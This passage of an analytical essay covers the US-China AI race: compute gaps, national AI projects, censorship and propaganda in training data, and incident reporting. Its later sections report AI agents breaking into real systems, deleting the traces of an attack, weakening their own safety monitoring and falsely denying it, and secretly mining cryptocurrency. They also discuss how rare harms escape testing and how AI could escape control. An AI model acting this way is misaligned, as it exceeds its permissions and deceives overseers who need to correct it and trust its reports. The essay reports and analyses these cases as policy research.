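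Such limits may keep knowledge and staff in China for a while, but they also give ambitious founders a reason to start their companies elsewhere. We can't easily measure the effect, because nobody counts the companies that people decide not to start. American policy is discouraging Chinese researchers too. After the November rule, a researcher at a leading technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up model training.

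### Why Dan Wang changed his mind

Wang used to think that China had almost every advantage in the long run except compute. It had more electricity and researchers, and was better at getting its industries to use AI. If it could learn to make advanced chips, or persuade Washington to sell them, he thought it would probably win.

During 2026 he became more doubtful, mainly because the compute gap kept growing. He also gave more weight to China's domestic problems. Besides fearing the state and its restrictions on Nvidia chips, Chinese laboratories have to sell their products in a weak economy, with high unemployment and cautious consumers. By mid-November China's main share index had fallen 12 per cent since the start of the year, while the American market had risen about 10 per cent. American laboratories earn far more revenue, which they use to hire researchers and buy more compute.

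His earlier view still has some merit. The American lead is short, and a single theft could remove most of it. Rhodium Group estimates that the compute gap could shrink to between three and five times by 2030 if China expands chip production quickly, and other forecasters have already underestimated Chinese chipmaking machines. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that strict controls only speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant, though his company profits from selling to China. Wang thinks that Chinese researchers who want to combine AI with robots might have found a better route to general intelligence than the American focus on models.

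Wang's newer view looks stronger for the next few years, because chip factories take years to build and laboratories need chips now. His earlier view could still prove right in the 2030s. Much depends on whether a few years' lead in compute lets one side pull permanently ahead.

### A national AI project

Some Americans want their government to direct AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and also compared it to the Manhattan Project. But the mission gives government scientists an AI platform for their own research and leaves companies to build the most capable models.

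A national project could help frontier AI most with building power stations, data centres and chip factories, and with training larger versions of a model that already works. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls at a steady rate as training compute grows. Their figures imply that five times the compute cuts the error by about 8 per cent. Because the return is that predictable, it is reasonable for a government to pool money and chips for larger training runs.

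China might gain a lot from pooling its compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If that Chinese laboratory has between a quarter and a third of China's compute, pooling all the country's compute would roughly match the American laboratory's. But Beijing would have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and chips of different makes in different provinces do not work well together on one training run. If the United States pooled its compute too, it would be as far ahead as before.

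New methods are much harder to plan, because nobody knows in advance which will work. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute. Testing a new idea on a small model uses 1 unit and has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a major improvement, while training a full-sized model uses 50. If independent teams test 50 different ideas, the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent, and the remaining 50 units are enough to train a full-sized model that uses it. If a cautious committee approves only five tests, the chance falls to 10 per cent. As in the earlier example of the two reviewers, a loose approval rule works better for small experiments than for large ones, which need a strict rule.

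A central project could keep small experiments easy to start by owning the chips but letting many teams decide what to try. The Manhattan Project did something similar when it built plants for both uranium and plutonium. But a director under pressure to meet a deadline will be tempted to concentrate on the method that looks best at the time. A national project would also reduce the number of independent employers, so researchers whose ideas the director rejected might have nowhere else to pursue them. If Beijing had given all its chips to the national team of 2017 and 2018, Liang could not have bought the ones he needed to start DeepSeek.

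The United States seems to have less to gain from a national project. Its laboratories can already raise enormous sums and have most of the world's best chips. The government could help more with electricity, permits and protection against spies, all without merging the laboratories.

### When AI does the research

AI that can propose and test new methods would let a state mobilise more of the research process. A government cannot order its scientists to have good ideas, and they may emigrate if it treats them badly. With such AI, new ideas would depend less on scientists and more on compute, which a state can commandeer. A government with more chips could run more of these systems, so China's larger number of human researchers would be less of an advantage.

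The United States would benefit first, because it has more compute. Parrack argues that 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root, because extra researchers and experiments partly duplicate one another. If an American laboratory starts six months ahead and works 1.9 times as fast for a year, it makes almost 23 months of progress at its Chinese rival's pace. The rival makes 12, so the lead grows from six months to about 17. This assumes that the Chinese laboratory can't copy anything, and Parrack warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal or distil the models.

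Parrack uses the same numbers to argue that the United States can slow down and still keep up with China's research. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China spends half of its unit on research, the United States can match that with half a unit of its own. That leaves it 8.5 units for safety, security and deployment, 17 times China's 0.5. If the compute ratio falls to three by 2030, as it does in one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the same calculation leaves the United States with only five times as much, which makes the argument much weaker.

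People disagree about how suddenly AI will improve. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as a matter of degree. Laboratories have used AI to write code for years. Models cannot yet design their successors without human help, but they may soon be able to. Anthropic and others think this step could give the leader a decisive advantage within months, so they want strict export controls now. Huang thinks it will be another stage in ordinary progress. China's strength in power stations and factories will have time to matter if Huang is right, but may come too late if Anthropic is.

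### Can anyone win the race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would defeat its own purpose. They accept the assumptions people use to justify the race, namely that the first country to build such a system could overpower every other and that governments know this.

If those assumptions hold, they argue, the country that is behind has a strong reason to stop the leader by force. It might attack data centres before the system is finished, because it would be helpless once the leader had the system. The leader would find it hard to hide a project this size. If its security is poor, spies will help the rival keep up, as Fuchs did for the Soviet Union, but better security gives the rival more reason to attack.

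If the leading state avoids a war, it still has to control a system that can defeat the armies of great powers, after a race that left little time to learn how. Even if its scientists manage this, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy even if its government wins a race it entered to protect democracy.

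Governments could still race if they distrusted each other enough. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks China has a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, but it would hold back if inspections could cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent.

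They therefore compare the race to a game in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their invented payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above one-ninth, so a little trust is enough. But this depends on a lone winner getting only 2. A government that expected to control the system and keep its rivals from attacking might value victory at 12, more than mutual restraint, and would then race whatever the other side did.

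The argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to bring total military dominance. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, a country six months behind has little reason to start a war, but a crash programme is also less justified. Katzke and Futerman are less convincing about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but in 2026 the companies closest to building such a system also sell AI to the public, and they can use similar chips for both. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre much more easily than find out what the chips were doing.

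## 2022 to 2026: AI and what rulers get to know

Beria kept a secret-police officer in every nuclear plant, and Mao sent his bodyguards home to find out whether their villages were starving. A ruler today can also use sensors, cameras and AI models, which, unlike officials, have no career reason to hide bad news. If the information from them were accurate, an authoritarian state could keep the advantages of command and still learn early that a project was failing.

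### Going around the officials

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in 2018 that AI might turn an old weakness of dictatorships into a strength. Their attempts to collect all information in one place used to overwhelm them, but machine learning improves with more data. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, quotes this argument to attack it. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, adds that AI helps autocrats deal with disloyal agents, presumably because they need fewer people to carry out surveillance.

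The same reasoning applies to a weapons project. If five levels of officials each pass on 80 per cent of the bad news, the leader hears about a third of it. If an AI model reads the engineers' test logs and reports directly to him, only the engineers can soften the news, and he hears 80 per cent. But engineers who know that the model reads their logs may leave out more failures. If they record fewer than a third of them, he is worse informed than before.

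Sensors avoid this problem as long as nobody tampers with them, which is why Beijing's automatic air-pollution monitors worked.

### How the feedback loop works

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, replied that AI could leave autocrats worse informed. AI models are trained on records that people make, and in a dictatorship those records are distorted because citizens keep their complaints to themselves and officials report the numbers that will get them promoted. A model trained on these records reproduces the distortions in output that looks like objective measurement.

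The model's decisions then change the data it learns from. Suppose 1,000 people post about a new policy and 400 of them complain. A censorship model deletes half of the complaints, and the people who wrote them stop posting. The next batch of data has 200 complaints in 800 posts, or 25 per cent. After two more rounds, complaints are down to 8 per cent, although 400 people are still angry. If the leader uses another model to gauge public opinion, the policy will appear to have become popular, even though nobody has lied to him. He may then extend it.

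Policing can go wrong in the same way. If police use a model that assigns more officers to districts with many past arrests, they will make more arrests there, which seems to confirm that the model was right. Farrell and his co-authors accept that this happens in democracies too, but people treated unfairly because of an algorithm can protest there with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the algorithm may have the same bias as the officials, and nobody can safely point it out.

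Their best example of falsified records is from Wuhan. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting infectious diseases so that news of an outbreak would reach Beijing quickly. When a similar disease appeared in late 2019, the local authorities punished a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned about it, and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings there were over. The reporting system could not help because it depended on local people to enter the cases.

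Farrell has since described the essay's claims as plausible rather than proven. They are most convincing about public opinion and records that officials write themselves, and much less convincing about physical quantities, because a satellite can photograph a half-empty wheat field whatever the commune reports. A leader who had good satellites and wanted to check would probably have discovered the false harvest reports of 1958 within a season.

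### Censored training data

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the argument with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Farrell explains that Yang scored the posts with a Chinese social media company's real model for detecting politically sensitive content. AI trained on censored posts was poor at recognising dangerous ones, because people had learned not to write them. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but the AI improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control.

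The accuracy of the censor's AI fell further during crises, when people said what they really thought, according to Yang's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The AI is therefore least reliable during crises, when the government needs it most.

In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe how autocracies can train their censorship systems on free speech from democracies, while their own propaganda gets into AI that democracies build. A ruler can therefore use foreign data to replace some of the information that censorship removes at home. This works for political slang, which Chinese speakers also use on Twitter, but not for internal military problems, such as which of Xi's missile silos have faulty lids.

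There is good evidence that propaganda affects AI models in both authoritarian and democratic states. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points out that Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found 3.1 million Chinese documents in a large public collection of training text that matched material the state had scripted or curated. They then gave an American open model, Llama 2, extra training on such material. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's.

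They also compared commercial models' answers in 37 countries' main languages with their answers in English. Answers were more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This comparison can't prove that state media caused the difference, but the experiment with Llama shows how they could have. A ruler who asks such a model about his own government may get answers that repeat what his state media have published.

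### What Chinese models leave out

Chinese law also requires developers to restrict political content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the others less than 3 per cent. Some of the answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

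| | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, questions in Chinese | 10–60% | 0–3% |
| Completely inaccurate answers | 8–22% | 6–10% |

The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology is unlikely to be the main reason. Pan and Xu caution that they did not prove regulation caused the gap.

When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that newer models give users this warning less often. They showed politically sensitive pictures to nine models that can interpret images, or asked about the subjects by name. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9 to about 5 per cent, while answers that promoted the official account rose from 5 to 33 per cent.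 Some answers described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade. All the models tested were small. The overall difference between Chinese and foreign models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the change within Qwen is the more interesting result.

Human censors in China have often left up criticism of officials, which Beijing can learn from, but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same priority in Chinese AI models. They refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering would support the government. They also refused more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or invented country. But they refused some requests for criticism that could not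 have helped organise anyone.

Liu and colleagues suggest that companies block even useful criticism for commercial reasons, since they gain little by allowing it and risk punishment if they allow too much. If people increasingly use AI to write petitions and complaints, Beijing could lose information it wants.

Most of these experiments are about dissidents and protests, and a model that gives no answers about Liu Xiaobo may still give excellent ones about reactor physics. The risk is greater when a technical failure has become politically embarrassing. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked DeepSeek's model about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, the output defended suppressing the parents' protests and restricting news coverage to avoid "unnecessary social panic". A health official who relied on the model would get bad advice about the kind of news that officials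 tend to suppress.

A government could avoid some of this by giving its leaders an uncensored model, but foreign models have biases too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described nearly 4,000 political figures and found ideological differences even among American models. An uncensored model would also have to learn about Chinese projects from records written by frightened officials.

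### False alarms and missed threats

Even with honest data, a ruler has to decide how suspicious his system should be. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A model gives each person a risk score, and the police investigate everyone above some threshold. With a low threshold they harass many innocent people, and with a high one they miss real opponents.

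In their example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It catches nearly all ten but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two rows use invented figures for higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
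|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 1,000 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 100 |

A better model would improve every row, but the ruler would still have to choose among them. Anastasopoulos and Lian think China tends to swing between extremes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a health code on people's phones turned red to keep them at home. Local officials enforced the rules rigidly for almost three years, until protests spread in November 2022. Beijing then abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks.

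The dilemma may be less severe than this suggests. Police can use a cheap second check to narrow 10,000 names to a few hundred, and some rulers care little about innocent people. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) accepts that surveillance has worked as the authorities intended in some places, such as Xinjiang, but doubts that it gives autocrats a general advantage.

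Most of the trouble in this example arises because threats are rare, and failing projects are more common. Suppose 200 of a government's 1,000 projects are failing. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time would flag 198 of the failures and 8 of the 800 sound projects, so 96 per cent of its alarms would be correct. AI should therefore be much better at auditing projects than at finding dissidents, if it gets honest data.

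Officials will try to prevent that. In 2022, customers of several failing rural banks in Henan planned to travel there and protest, and local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Anyone in Beijing who looked only at the health data would have seen an outbreak instead of a banking scandal. The trick failed because the customers complained online and journalists reported it. The city then punished the officials responsible.

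A ruler who learns the truth still needs people to act on it. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out repression can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its rules on head coverings, but many women kept breaking them. Similarly, even with accurate pollution data from a steel town, Beijing could still depend for enforcement on a mayor who needs the steelworks' taxes.

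### Who hears that an AI system is unsafe?

AI models are also a strategic technology, and some of their failures are much easier to hide than others. A laboratory cannot hide for long that its model is weak, because customers will compare it with others. In the engineer's calculation, the chance of discovery is close to one, as it was for Stalin's bomb designers. Dangerous behaviour is easier to hide because it may appear only in rare situations. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Once customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it will do harm about 100 times a day.

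Such news can travel slowly in democracies. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable". An agent inside a data portal emits nothing that neighbouring countries can measure, whereas radiation picked up by Swedish detectors revealed the Chernobyl accident within two days.

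The American laboratories eventually published a great deal about their models' misbehavior. By mid-October OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed both the set-up and the models, which had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

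These reports cover only what the companies noticed and chose to publish. In a blog post, *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, the Chinese science writer Fang (2026) says that OpenAI did not know one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, because the model had deleted the traces of the attack. The post is a weak source for this, but if the account is true, the case is a good example of an independent check.

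AI agents can also stop bad news from reaching the people who run them. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A laboratory that relies on agents to check other agents adds a level to its reporting chain, and fear of punishment plays no part in whether the agents at that level report honestly.

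### What Chinese laboratories have to report

China's rules are designed to inform the state quickly. Under regulations in force since November 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Officials may be lenient with a company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, which is sensible because it gives companies a reason to report incidents rather than hide them. A break-in to a government database by an AI agent would presumably count as a serious incident if it did enough damage.

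The rules do not require companies to tell the public, and telling outsiders first can be risky. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, software used on servers worldwide, and alerted the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly.

Beijing might therefore have heard about something like the Medicare breach sooner than Canberra did. But if a Chinese company's report left something out, few outsiders could tell. Chinese newspapers can't freely investigate the report, and a competitor or foreign victim may never see it.

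Chinese laboratories have published far fewer incidents than American ones. They may have had fewer, since their models are some months behind, or they may have failed to notice or report more of them. They do disclose some. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from Alibaba, describes an agent that, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers found out from a firewall alert.

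Chinese regulators also examine models before companies offer them to the public, which could give the state an early view of dangerous ones. But much of this work is political. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of audits with "a strong focus" on how models answer politically sensitive questions. Laboratories will prepare for the test they have to pass, and a model that answers questions about Taiwan exactly as regulators want can still be capable of hacking computers.

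### Could Beijing hold back dangerous AI?

Gardels expects the Communist Party to stop any AI that threatens its rule. He thinks open societies can at best hope that AI companies slow down voluntarily. His view has some support, since Beijing halted Ant's stock market listing ten days after Jack Ma's speech and could presumably stop a training run as quickly.

The power to stop a dangerous project helps a government only if it recognises the danger. Gardels cites a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, as evidence that China does. Chen first warns that hostile forces will use AI to spread rumours and "incite confrontational sentiments", then turns to cyberattacks and espionage. These are mostly things enemies might do with AI, whereas the danger in the American incidents came from the laboratories' own systems. Gardels himself notes that official propaganda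 calls Western warnings about loss of control fear-mongering.

Beijing may also not want to stop. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of recent Chinese statements, reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, and no government can recall a model once people around the world have copies.

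Open societies have shown a little more restraint than Gardels expected, though mostly the voluntary kind he describes. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for slower development and outside evaluators inside every leading AI company. OpenAI withheld a model in September. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to one that doesn't, so Gardels is right that a government able to restrain all companies would have an advantage.

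Some warnings about AI can reach China's top leaders. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

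The essay appeared amid existing Chinese concern about AI risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic. In August, 余's *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), a column on Sina, a large Chinese website, openly discussed human extinction, relying largely on research from Oxford and forecasts from the United States. Chinese leaders can learn about the dangers of AI from American disclosures, much as Chinese censors can learn from Twitter.

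The *Qiushi* essay's significance for policy is less clear. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slower development. It also blames nobody in China. A general warning about advanced AI is closer to Nie Rongzhen's reports of technical obstacles than to Peng Dehuai's letter, because someone can give it without telling the leader that he has made a mistake. We will learn more if a Chinese laboratory has to tell Xi that a model he publicly praised has broken into a hospital's computers, and that the laboratory's engineers had known for a month that this might happen.
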